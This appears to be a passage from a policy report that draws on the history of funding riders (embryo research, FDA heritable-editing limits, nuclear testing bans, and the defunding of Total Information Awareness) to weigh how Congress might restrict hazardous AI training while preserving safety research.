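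Both readings had an awkward consequence. The government accepted that the amendment bars funding for derivation. Because the amendment covers only "research", the government had to maintain that derivation is research in its own right. The plaintiffs replied that extracting cells answers no scientific question and counts as research only as part of a larger project. But their reading made a single derivation part of every later project that used the cells, including projects by strangers many years later. The majority thought NIH's reading made at least as much sense.

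### Why the court deferred to NIH

The judges applied Chevron deference, a rule named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. Under this rule, if Congress had not clearly settled a question, a court accepted the responsible agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. The D.C. Circuit found the clause ambiguous because "research" could mean either a single project or an extended process. It considered NIH's reading reasonable because the clause is written in the present tense, and because Congress had kept renewing it while knowing that NIH funded stem cell work, which helped to show what Congress thought the words meant.

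The plaintiffs also argued that federal grants increase demand for stem cell lines, which encourages people to destroy more embryos and so puts those embryos at risk. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and decided the appeal in NIH's favour. The court explained that the ban covers embryos that the funded research itself puts at risk, and that Congress had not banned research that merely creates an incentive to harm embryos.

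NIH's victory had a weaker legal basis than the result suggests. The 2012 panel considered itself bound by the 2011 decision, but two of its three judges wrote that the court should never have deferred to NIH. Henderson pointed out that Congress had not put any agency in charge of interpreting the rider, which applied to several departments. Without deference, she would have struck down the guidelines. Judge Brown agreed about deference but would still have upheld the guidelines, because Congress had accepted stem cell funding through its renewals and committee reports. She added that the ruling meant only that the earlier result could stand, "not that the decision was correct in all respects".

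The Supreme Court has since overruled Chevron, so judges would now decide for themselves what an unclear rider on AI training meant. An agency defending safety grants also could not use Brown's argument in the rider's first year, because Congress would not yet have renewed the rider. Vague wording would therefore leave AI safety researchers more exposed than stem cell researchers were in 2011.

### Where the banned work went

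The amendment barred NIH from paying to derive stem cells from embryos, but laboratories continued to derive them with money from other sources. By January 2026, according to NIH (2026), the agency had approved 503 of the resulting lines for use in the research it funds, more than 200 of them with mutations linked to diseases.

States provided some of the replacement money, and California set up a large stem cell programme. But state money did not remove the need for federal grants, and the University of California and the State of Wisconsin both filed briefs supporting NIH in the Sherley case. The district judge assumed that scientists could still seek private funding if NIH stopped paying, but the D.C. Circuit found from the record that such funding was "not generally available". That finding rests on what the parties submitted, so it is only rough evidence of how much private money existed.

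The change of funder also affected oversight. Varmus had argued in an NIH statement (1999) that federal involvement leads to more openness among scientists and more public scrutiny. A scientist who derives cells with private money has no grant conditions to follow. But NIH recovered some influence in 2009 by refusing to fund work on cell lines whose derivation broke its rules on consent and payment. A laboratory that wanted federally funded scientists to use its cells then had a reason to follow those rules, even though NIH had not paid to derive the cells. A federal agency could use similar conditions to influence how companies train the AI models that its grantees study.

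Scientists now submit fewer new embryonic stem cell lines for approval, and the most recent approval was in December 2023. NIH's spending on embryonic stem cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while its spending on adult cells reprogrammed to behave like them has grown. In January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new lines and asked the public whether other methods could replace embryonic cells. Grantees may still use the 503 approved lines. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* reported that the main professional society for stem cell scientists asked NIH in April to lift the pause, warning that it could disrupt clinical research on serious diseases.

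The pause works much like Bush's cut-off date, and NIH introduced it even though the amendment had not changed. Both the House and the Senate had kept the amendment in their fiscal 2026 bills, according to ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025). A researcher who depends on a favourable reading of a funding restriction can lose funding whenever the administration changes.

### Research on the safety of fertility treatment

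The amendment also blocked research intended to improve fertility treatment. The 1994 panel had supported studies of how to improve IVF and how to detect genetic abnormalities in embryos, according to a government brief that Henderson quoted. To find out whether a new fluid for growing embryos damages them, a team would have to expose some embryos to it and then examine them, which would probably destroy them. NIH cannot pay for that experiment, but it can pay for a study that follows the health of children born after IVF, because that study puts no embryos at risk. So federal money can help discover harm after a clinic has adopted a method, but often cannot help test the method first.

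That leaves much of the work to private clinics. The ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention and an opponent of public funding for IVF, claims that the American fertility industry operates "free from baseline regulations, requirements, and reporting standards" (ERLC, 2025). This is an exaggeration, since federal law requires clinics to report their success rates to the CDC. The claim is also about regulation, so it isn't evidence of how much safety research clinics do.

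Excluding NIH very likely reduced the number of embryo studies, but there is little evidence on how many the amendment prevented. For gun violence, researchers could compare publications before and after 1996. Embryo research has no earlier period of normal funding to use as a comparison, because Congress banned the funding before NIH could act on the panel's advice. Clinics may also have run useful tests and kept the results to themselves.

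### The rider on the Food and Drug Administration

Another rider affects research that no federal agency pays for. Companies and doctors who want to test a new drug or biological product on people must first submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial cannot lawfully begin until the application takes effect. Section 734 of the fiscal 2027 bill forbids the FDA to use its funds to receive an application for research that creates a human embryo with a heritable genetic change or modifies an embryo to have one. It also bars any such application from taking effect, as FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains.

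Researchers denied federal money under Dickey-Wicker can look for funding elsewhere. Private money does not get them around the FDA rider, because the rider withholds funds from the regulator whose permission they need. The rider therefore has the effect of a ban on private trials, although it only restricts federal spending. The FDA cannot make an exception for a promising treatment, because it is not allowed to accept an application for it.

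The rider's wording covers attempts to produce children with edited genes, but it also covers mitochondrial replacement, a treatment meant to prevent inherited disease. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA cause diseases that affect about one in 5,000 births and can be fatal.

In the main British method, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and move its nuclear DNA into a donor's egg whose nucleus they have removed. The child inherits nearly all its DNA from its parents and about 0.1% from the donor, according to Superinteressante's *Nasce primeiro bebê do Reino Unido com o DNA de três pessoas*. The change is heritable in girls, who can pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children, but normally not in boys. Someone might therefore argue that the rider does not apply to a trial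 that uses only male embryos. But FDA officials would have to accept that argument before spending any money on receiving the application, and they would risk breaking the Antideficiency Act if they were wrong.

Britain allows the same treatment under licence. Parliament legalised it in 2015, and a clinic in Newcastle obtained the country's only licence two years later. In July 2025 the Newcastle team announced that eight babies had been born and another pregnancy was under way, according to LBC's *Eight babies born in the UK thanks to new IVF technique* (2025). Their seven mothers were all at high risk of passing on severe disease, but none of the babies showed signs of it. SciTechDaily's *DNA From Three People Creates Healthy Babies Free of Genetic Disease* (2025) reported that Wellcome, a British medical charity, and the National Health Service in England supported the work.

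These results are encouraging, but the trial was small. The British regulator approved 32 women for the treatment, and the clinic used eggs from 19 of them, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Mitochondrial donation a triumph of scientific innovation and so much more*. Harmful mitochondrial DNA in the babies ranged from undetectable to 16% in blood and 20% in urine. The oldest child was just over two, and traces of the mother's mitochondria can increase over time and sometimes overtake the donor's, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre complained that a lot of research money had not yet produced "a dramatic clinical advance". By 2026, further British data had led some scientists to reconsider the risks and benefits, according to UA.News'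 *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks*, which relayed a report by the health news site STAT.

The treatment may turn out to be less useful than its supporters hope. Britain can find out through its supervised programme, and Australia is preparing a national trial, but the United States cannot run one. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, clinics in countries without proper oversight offer versions of the treatment, some for general infertility, with no convincing evidence that it works. An American doctor announced the world's first birth from the treatment in 2016, before the Newcastle clinic had its licence.

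Copying the FDA rider for AI could leave the government knowing less about dangerous models without stopping companies from training them. Companies do not need a federal agency's permission to train a model, so they could continue even if an agency refused to receive their applications. If Congress barred an agency from spending money to receive or review hazardous models, the agency's own testers could not examine a model that a company had already built.

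### Studying a model that someone else trained

The stem cell dispute is a closer guide to AI research. Training resembles derivation because a developer does it once, at great expense, and other people can then use copies of the result. Suppose a law barred federal money for "research in which a hazardous model is trained". On NIH's reading of similar words, a university could use a grant to do interpretability research on a hazardous model that a company had already trained, or to test whether the model could break into computer networks. On the plaintiffs' reading, it could use the grant for neither, because the company's training would count as the first stage of the university's research.

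Rabb's argument would not help the university, because it relied on the fact that stem cells are not embryos and cannot become them, and a copy of a dangerous model is still a dangerous model. A ban on research "involving" hazardous models would therefore cover evaluation and interpretability work on them, however narrowly a court read the word "research". A restriction on training would leave more room for that work. Even then, some safety researchers need to train their copy of a model further, which would be more like deriving new stem cells than ordering them from a university.

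A cut-off date would also work less well for AI than it did for stem cells. In 2009, scientists could still do useful research on stem cell lines from 2001, but tests on an eight-year-old AI model would reveal little about the risks of current ones. Conditions on where a model came from, like those in NIH's 2009 rules for stem cell lines, would let researchers study current models. An agency might fund studies of any model that a developer had trained for its own purposes without federal money. The incentive argument would be weaker for AI, since a university's grant to test a model is unlikely to lead a company that trains models for its customers to train another one.

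The D.C. Circuit left open a question that would come up often in AI. The plaintiffs suggested that a scientist might derive a stem cell line with private money and then ask NIH for a grant to study it. The court saw that this would link the destruction of the embryo more closely to the funded research, but it declined to rule on a hypothetical case. AI companies often employ safety researchers to study models their colleagues have just trained. If such a company applied for a federal grant to test its own hazardous model, a court would have to decide whether the training and the testing were separate projects.

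## Nuclear weapons restrictions that made exceptions for safety

Congress wrote safety exceptions into two restrictions on nuclear weapons work, unlike the embryo research ban, which has no exception for studies meant to make fertility treatment safer. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment of 1992 halted underground nuclear tests but allowed up to 15 more, mainly to make warheads safer. The Spratt-Furse provision of 1993 barred research that "could lead to" production of a new low-yield weapon, but allowed research on the safety of existing ones. The government never carried out any of the permitted tests, and Congress repealed the research ban after ten years. Meanwhile the government spent billions of dollars a year maintaining its weapons without exploding them.

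### Fifteen tests, under conditions

By 1992 Russia had stopped testing and was asking the United States to do the same. The House added a provision to the annual energy spending bill that halted testing for one year unless the former Soviet Union tested. The Senate Appropriations Committee preferred to let the president approve any test he certified as in the national interest "for the purposes of safety". Senator Bennett Johnston defended this version in a debate printed in the Congressional Record, saying that the government planned four or perhaps five tests that year and that he believed all but one were for safety. By his count, the committee's exception would have left nearly the whole programme lawful.

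Johnston made a serious case for testing by putting into the record a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons. None had caused a nuclear explosion, but two, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, had scattered nuclear material widely.

Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell replaced the committee's text with a stricter version, which became section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992). Under section 507, a test counted as a safety test only if the device contained a newly installed safety feature, whatever purpose officials gave for the test. The feature had to be one of three: an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, a plutonium core that can withstand a fire, or a detonation system with better protection against accidental firing.

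The section banned all underground tests until July 1993. From then until the end of September 1996, it allowed them within these limits:

- The government could carry out at most five tests in the period covered by each annual report to Congress, and 15 in all.
- One test in each period could check a weapon's reliability instead of a safety feature, if the president certified that this was "vital to the national security interests of the United States".
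- Britain, which had no test site of its own, could use one test in each period, and it counted towards the limit.
- Congress had 90 days after each report to pass a resolution against the planned tests, and 60 days after a reliability certificate.

Testing had to stop after September 1996 unless another country tested. A rider usually restricts only the money in its own act, and only for one fiscal year. The drafters avoided both limits by beginning Section 507 with "Hereafter" and covering money from "this Act or any other Act" for 1993 "or for any other fiscal year".

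President George H. W. Bush called the section "highly objectionable" on the day he signed the bill, complaining in *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992) that it made American testing depend on what another country did. But the bill also funded the Energy Department, including a giant particle accelerator that he praised in the same statement. He could have vetoed a free-standing test ban without blocking that funding.

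### Why nobody used the exception

In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American warheads, wanted six each, and the other three were for Britain. O'Leary called a meeting and invited outside experts, including the physicist Frank von Hippel, who opposed testing. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, describes how poorly the proposals fitted the law.

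The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was the less sensitive explosive, for warheads on submarine missiles. The Navy had already refused it because it could make the warheads heavier and so reduce the missiles' range. That refusal also mattered legally. In *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study written for the Navy, Marsh (1993) concluded that the Energy Department could test a safety feature only in a warhead that the armed services had committed to deploy. Other proposed tests would have filled gaps in basic physics or examined devices that other countries might build. These tests might have taught the government something about safety broadly, but the exception did not cover them. The laboratories also did not seem to have a specific doubt about any weapon that would justify a reliability test.

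A determined president could probably still have found a lawful test to run. In May 1993 the administration was moving towards allowing some, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton May OK Resuming Underground Nuclear Tests*. When O'Leary concluded that none were necessary, the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, but President Clinton sided with her. In a radio address that July, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1993), he accepted that more tests could bring "some additional improvements in safety and reliability", but decided that they would do more harm by encouraging other countries to resume testing and weakening efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. After China tested in October, Clinton told the Energy Department to get ready to test the following year, but no American test followed.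 A British test that had been nearly ready, with instruments hanging over a hole 1,600 feet deep, never took place.

Money made the decision easier for the laboratories to accept. Von Hippel recalls the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, telling O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they received "as much funding for not testing" as they had for testing. This is one participant's memory of a meeting 26 years earlier, but later budgets are consistent with it.

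Sidney Drell, a physicist who had long advised the government on weapons, favoured testing for a different reason. Clinton wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Drell thought the laboratory directors would support it only if they could run their tests first. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts that the weapons could be maintained without tests. Opponents also argued that other countries could cheat undetected.

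### Research that "could lead to" a weapon

The Spratt-Furse provision, named after Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, applied much earlier in a weapon's development. It barred research and development "which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, the explosive force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Congress included it in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993), an authorising law, so it did not need annual renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*, the House Armed Services Committee feared that very small warheads would blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, and doubted that the military needed them when it had precise conventional weapons.

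Spratt-Furse depended on what somebody might eventually build with the results of a project, whereas the embryo research ban depends on what happens during the project. The word "could" set no minimum probability, and "lead to" did not limit how many steps could separate the research from the weapon. Read literally, the words could have covered a lot of ordinary weapons physics. For example, a large nuclear weapon starts with a smaller fission explosion, so a better computer model of that explosion might also help someone design a small weapon.

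Congress exempted three kinds of research. The laboratories could design test devices with yields below five kilotons, modify existing weapons to address safety or reliability concerns, and do research to address proliferation, such as studying a bomb that another country might build. A four-kiloton test device might be physically almost identical to a forbidden weapon, but it was lawful because nobody planned to produce it for the stockpile. The safety exception was easier to check because the weapon being modified had to exist already. The proliferation exception specified a concern but not an activity, so officials had more room to interpret it.

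Even so, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme, claimed that the provision had a chilling effect. It argued, mainly from the provision's wording, that scientists could not be sure a new idea would never contribute to a small weapon, so they might avoid work that Congress had meant to allow. To show that this had happened, the agency would have needed examples of permitted projects that the laboratories had dropped.

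Defenders of the provision could point to its exceptions and to testimony from NNSA. In March 2003 Everet Beckner, who ran the agency's defence programmes, told a House committee that NNSA did not need repeal that year to carry out its fiscal 2004 plans, although repeal would be prudent eventually (quoted in Physics Today's *Pentagon revamps nuclear doctrine*). This weakens the claim that the ban had a chilling effect but does not disprove it, because NNSA had drawn up those plans while the ban was in force, and cautious officials might have left out doubtful projects.

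The budget requests also leave it unclear whether the ban had held back much research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, NNSA requested $6.0 million for fiscal 2004 and $9.0 million for fiscal 2005 for exploratory weapons research other than its earth-penetrating bomb, including computer modelling and studies of new warhead designs. If the ban had held back much research, a bigger increase might have followed its repeal, but one year's request is weak evidence.

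### What remained after the repeal

Congress repealed the ban in November 2003. The Energy Department could now do research on a low-yield weapon, but it could not begin engineering development unless Congress specifically authorised it, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. This rule was easier to apply than the ban, because weapons projects pass through formal phases and somebody has to approve each move to the next. In 2018 Congress loosened the limit, and the U.S. Code now requires only that the energy secretary specifically request the money.

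The U.S. Code still uses the phrase "could lead to" in a budget rule. The energy secretary must specifically request funds for any planned research that could lead to production of a new nuclear weapon, and Congress must authorise the money before the work begins. The broad wording does less damage here because an official who is unsure whether a project qualifies can list it in the budget. Under Spratt-Furse, she would have had to drop the project or take a legal risk.

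An AI law could divide its rules in a similar way. A ban on research that "could lead to" hazardous training would threaten any project that taught scientists how to train models better, including much alignment research. The same wording would be more tolerable in a requirement to report projects to Congress. The ban could apply to a later, more definite step, such as starting a training run above a stated size.

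### Paying for a substitute

In November 1993 Clinton set up a programme, later known as science-based stockpile stewardship, to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. Full tests had shown whether a whole weapon worked. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15* (1993) replaced them with separate experiments on a weapon's parts and materials, whose results scientists would combine in computer simulations.

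Technicians remove weapons from the stockpile and test their components for signs of ageing. In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists use conventional explosives to compress a mock weapon core and record how the metal moves. They also compress real plutonium in subcritical experiments, which cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Powerful lasers reproduce some of the conditions inside the fusion stage of a weapon. Scientists then check their simulations against these measurements and data from the 1,054 US nuclear tests. If a simulation cannot reproduce the result of an old test, scientists need to correct it before they rely on it to predict how an ageing weapon will behave.

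The government still had to decide which experiments counted as tests, because Section 507 defined a "modern safety feature" but not a "test". Clinton's directive kept open the possibility of hydronuclear experiments, which can release a very small amount of nuclear energy. In 1995 Exon tried to remove a programme of these experiments from a defence bill, as the Congressional Record shows. The United States later adopted a zero-yield standard, which rules out any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. By May 2024 it had carried out 34 subcritical experiments under this standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

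Maintaining the weapons without tests was expensive. Von Hippel, who joined the White House staff in 1993, found an official there enforcing a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme, with wide freedom for the laboratories to decide how to spend it. Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, put spending on maintaining the weapons without tests at about $4.5 billion a year. The appropriation reached $6.273 billion in fiscal 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). These figures overstate the cost of replacing tests, because the account also pays for other weapons work the government would have needed anyway.

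Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which cost $3.5 billion, uses 192 lasers to heat and crush tiny fuel pellets and start nuclear fusion. Von Hippel noted in 2019 that it had not yet produced more energy than the lasers put in, which it first did in December 2022. He describes the project as a lifeline for Livermore, which some officials had considered unnecessary after the Cold War. By 2019, weapons spending was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 percent. He blames the high spending partly on stewardship and partly on poor management.

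Congress also set aside $211,326,000 for fiscal 1994 to maintain the Nevada test site and the ability to resume underground tests, according to the U.S. Code. The same section barred the use of any money to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere.

Critics predicted that stewardship would fail. After Clinton committed himself to a complete test ban in 1995, the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that nobody could maintain a reliable stockpile without testing, so he had in effect chosen to disarm. Two years earlier, Marsh had concluded that a reliable stockpile could be maintained without testing if the government kept the necessary materials and experts. The record so far favours Marsh. The laboratory directors assess the weapons every year, and in 2024 the head of NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test. The directors have an interest in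 the programme that funds their laboratories, and without a nuclear explosion nobody can directly check that the weapons work. But the directors could have asked for tests if they had lost confidence, and successive presidents of both parties kept the moratorium.

The weapons laboratories lost their main experiment but kept their staff and budgets and gained new machines, which gave them a reason to make the restriction work. The CDC, by contrast, lost its gun research money in 1996. A bargain for AI like the one the weapons laboratories got would offer the national laboratories money for evaluation and interpretability in return for giving up hazardous training, and the money would probably have to last for many years.

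### Testing since October 2025

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, and regularly does so without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought the president meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests.

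The following March, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had still made "no decision specifically on how or what any testing program would look like". He did not rule out underground explosions, Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reported. He also repeated the American charge that Russia and China have secretly carried out explosive tests, which both deny. On 30 September 2026 the government set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reported that it imitated a nuclear blast muffled by an underground cavity, a method China is alleged to use.

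The 1992 amendment would probably not stop a nuclear test. Its ban is still in the U.S. Code, but it no longer applies once a foreign state has tested after September 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Congress moved the ban to a different part of the code in 2003 and amended the section in 2013 without resetting this condition. Since 1998, the decision not to test has therefore depended mostly on presidents.

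The US government says it would need two to three years to prepare a nuclear test, and it has not funded test readiness as a separate programme since fiscal 2010. Resuming full tests also carries a strategic risk. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said other countries would then resume testing too, and would have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

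Only the government built and bought American nuclear weapons, so when Congress withheld money for tests, no company could pay for them instead. Private developers train frontier AI models with their own money, so a spending restriction would give Congress less control over AI than it had over warheads. Such a restriction could still control training at the national laboratories or under defence contracts, where the government is the customer.

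Having one customer also affected the safety exception, because the Navy could prevent the only safety tests on offer by refusing to deploy the improved warhead. An AI exception modelled on section 507 would cover training that adds a recognised safety feature to a model an agency intends to use. It would exclude deliberately flawed model organisms, because nobody intends to deploy them. An exception for any training done "for the purposes of safety" would include them, but a laboratory could describe most of its programme that way, which was also the weakness of the Senate committee's text.

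Nuclear tests were also easy to count. Each one required a deep shaft and months of preparation, and destroyed the device being tested. The largest AI training runs can be counted to some extent, because they occupy large data centres for long periods. But a developer can pause a run, restart it from a saved copy, or train the finished model further for a new purpose. A law that allowed five runs a year would have to define where one ends and the next begins. Unlike a warhead, a model can also be copied, and anyone who has its parameters can continue training it elsewhere.

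Congress could use yield, a physical quantity directly related to a weapon's destructive power. Marsh describes the laboratories' record of predicting yield before a test as "remarkably good", so officials could usually tell in advance whether a design would exceed five kilotons. A developer can also estimate training compute in advance, but compute is a much rougher guide to danger than yield, and a dangerous ability may be discovered only when somebody tests the finished model. Even with a measure as good as yield, the government took several years to agree on what counted as a nuclear test.

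The stewardship programme also relied on data from nearly five decades of explosions and on well-understood physics. AI researchers can experiment on small models or study existing ones, but they have no comparably reliable way to calculate how a much larger model will behave before anyone trains it. Money for substitutes for large training runs could pay for useful safety research, but those substitutes might not replace everything researchers learn from a large run.

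The foreign-test condition would be even harder to copy. Instruments around the world can detect most nuclear explosions, though governments still argue about the smallest ones. A training run in a foreign data centre produces no comparable signal. If an AI restriction ended when another country carried out hazardous training, the president might have to rely on secret intelligence to decide whether that had happened, and Congress would have difficulty checking that decision.

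## The 2003 closure of the Total Information Awareness programme

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research programme to detect terrorist plots by searching huge collections of records for suspicious patterns (data mining). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, began it in 2002. Congress cut off its money in September 2003 because members feared it would put innocent Americans under surveillance. Some of the search technology moved to the intelligence agencies, while the research on protecting privacy lost its funding.

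### Searching everyday records for plots

DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and hired John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser, to run it. He reasoned that terrorists have to travel and buy supplies before an attack, and that these transactions leave a pattern. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gives the hijackers of 11 September 2001 as the motivating example. They had taken flying lessons and bought one-way tickets with cash. Each act was legal, but a computer that connected them might have raised suspicion in time.

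DARPA planned to combine tools from about fifteen projects into one system. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), an audit that uses the name DARPA adopted in May 2003 to calm the public, gives the planned funding for most of them. These six matter most here:

| Project | Purpose | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| TIA prototype | Join the other tools into one working system | $53.8 million, 2003–2005 |
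| Genoa II | Help teams of analysts and officials reason together | $50.8 million, 2003–2005 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Find connections between people, places and events in text | $44.6 million, 2002–2005 |
| Bio-ALIRT | Detect a secret biological attack early, partly from health records | $33.4 million, 2002–2004 |
| Genisys | Let analysts search many databases as if they were one | $22.8 million, 2003–2005 |
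| Genisys Privacy Protection | Control what analysts can see, and detect misuse | $13.8 million, 2003–2005 |

A search on this scale produces false alarms. If a search of 200 million people wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would produce 200,000 false alarms. David Jensen, one of Poindexter's researchers, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result" (Sniffen, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, 2004). DARPA said in its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) that its researchers used only artificial data and foreign intelligence that the government already held legally. But the inspector general found that senior Pentagon officials expected to hand a successful system to law enforcement agencies too.

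DARPA also paid for research on how to search records without exposing the people in them. Teresa Lunt's team at the Palo Alto Research Center was developing a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and a private database. Somebody independent of the government would control it. If an analyst asked whether anyone had recently bought a certain chemical and rented a lorry, the device would return an answer without names, and would reveal an identity only to an authorised user. It would also block combinations of queries that could identify an ordinary citizen, and keep a log that nobody could alter. At Carnegie Mellon University, Latanya Sweeney wrote software that concealed names in the health records used by Bio-ALIRT.

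The privacy appliance might not have worked well enough. The National Research Council warned that protecting two databases separately does not protect the people in them if someone merges them. It also found few details on how one of the main masking methods would work in practice.

### The Wyden amendment

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote the first restriction, which Congress passed in February 2003 as part of *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*. It gave the administration 90 days to submit a report on TIA. Without the report, research money would stop unless the president certified that the deadline was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The report had to explain how each project would spend its money and when it might be ready for use. It also had to assess how well such systems would predict terrorist plans and how they would affect civil liberties.

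The amendment required a report but did not require Congress to approve its contents. DARPA finished the report on 20 May 2003, and the research continued. The inspector general later overstated the requirement, describing the amendment as stopping all funding until the Pentagon could prove that TIA did not violate privacy rights.

The amendment was stricter about using the results. No agency could deploy a finished component or transfer it to another agency until Congress had specifically authorised and funded its deployment. Wyden made exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not "United States persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents.

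### Section 8131 and its classified annex

In July 2003 the Pentagon cancelled FutureMAP, a project to predict events by letting people trade on them, after the press and Congress objected to what looked like betting on terrorism. Poindexter resigned the following month. By then both chambers had written new restrictions. The House version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), limited only deployment, while the Senate version, also in the Congressional Record, barred research money at every federal agency.

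The final text became section 8131 of the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). It barred the use of money from "this or any other Act" for TIA, and defined TIA to include its DARPA components and "any successor program" at any federal agency, so an agency could not escape the ban just by renaming a project or moving it. But the section has no language making it permanent, so it would normally have lapsed in September 2004 unless Congress renewed it.

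Section 8131 also made a large exception for a programme called "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". It left the description of that programme to a classified annex, so the public could not find out which projects the ban spared. Agencies could use the exempted tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against "non-United States citizens". On a plain reading, this limit protected citizens but not the permanent residents whom Wyden's amendment had covered.

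The order to close Poindexter's office was in the explanatory statement printed with the *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), not in section 8131 itself. The statement also let DARPA keep Bio-ALIRT, two wargaming projects and a group of speech and translation tools. It described these four as "not components of TIA" for the purposes of the ban, although the inspector general found that three had initially been part of the programme.

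### What moved and what ended

Sniffen, an Associated Press reporter, described the transfers in February 2004. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told him the surviving projects included some of the 18 in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery. Congressional officials would not say which programmes had moved and which had ended.

Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which sponsored research for the intelligence agencies, ran it from National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. At least six of the programme's contractors had also worked on Poindexter's programme.

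The National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) identified two of the transferred projects. The better documented was the TIA prototype, for which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract in late 2002. After the ban, an executive at the firm emailed subcontractors that "a new sponsor" would let them continue much of their work under the name "Basketball". A public Pentagon document described Basketball in the same words as the original contract and showed that it was being tested at a centre ARDA helped to run. Unnamed sources identified ARDA as the sponsor, which the document supports.

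The evidence about Genoa II depends more on unnamed intelligence sources, who said it had moved to ARDA under the name "Topsail". In October 2005 the government announced a $3.7 million Topsail contract with SAIC, the company that owned Hicks, and described the project's aims in almost the same words DARPA had used for Genoa II. But by February 2006 the Air Force laboratory that administered the contracts had said it was cancelling Topsail for lack of funds.

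Later accounts offer little independent confirmation. The National Research Council repeated the story in 2008 but cited the National Journal for it. When Wyden asked about the transfers at a Senate hearing in February 2006, the director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, asked to answer in closed session.

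The National Journal overstated the case when it wrote that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only". Some contractors lost their funding, and the head of one, Cycorp, told Sniffen that the shutdown had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in its budget. Section 8131 also openly allowed some tools to continue for foreign intelligence. Without the annex, nobody outside the government can check whether that permission covered Basketball and Topsail.

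The best evidence that the privacy research ended comes from the researchers who did it, Lunt and Sweeney. Both spoke on the record for *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns* (Sniffen, 2004), which reported that the administration had eliminated both their projects. The National Journal wrote more cautiously that ARDA "may have" dropped or scaled back the privacy tools built into the prototype. ARDA would not tell Sniffen whether it funded any privacy research, so it might have had a project of its own.

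### Why only the search tools found a sponsor

Before Congress acted, the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were among the organisations already testing TIA's search and analysis tools or planning to, according to the inspector general. These agencies wanted to find terrorists, and they had a secret budget that could pay for the tools after DARPA's money stopped.

The privacy tools would mainly have helped people whose records the government might search, who had no research budget. An agency had most reason to buy the tools if it wanted permission to search Americans' records, but section 8131 had just ruled out using the transferred tools for such searches. DARPA had suggested other uses for Lunt's methods, such as protecting intelligence sources and catching insiders who misused data, but these did not bring her a new sponsor.

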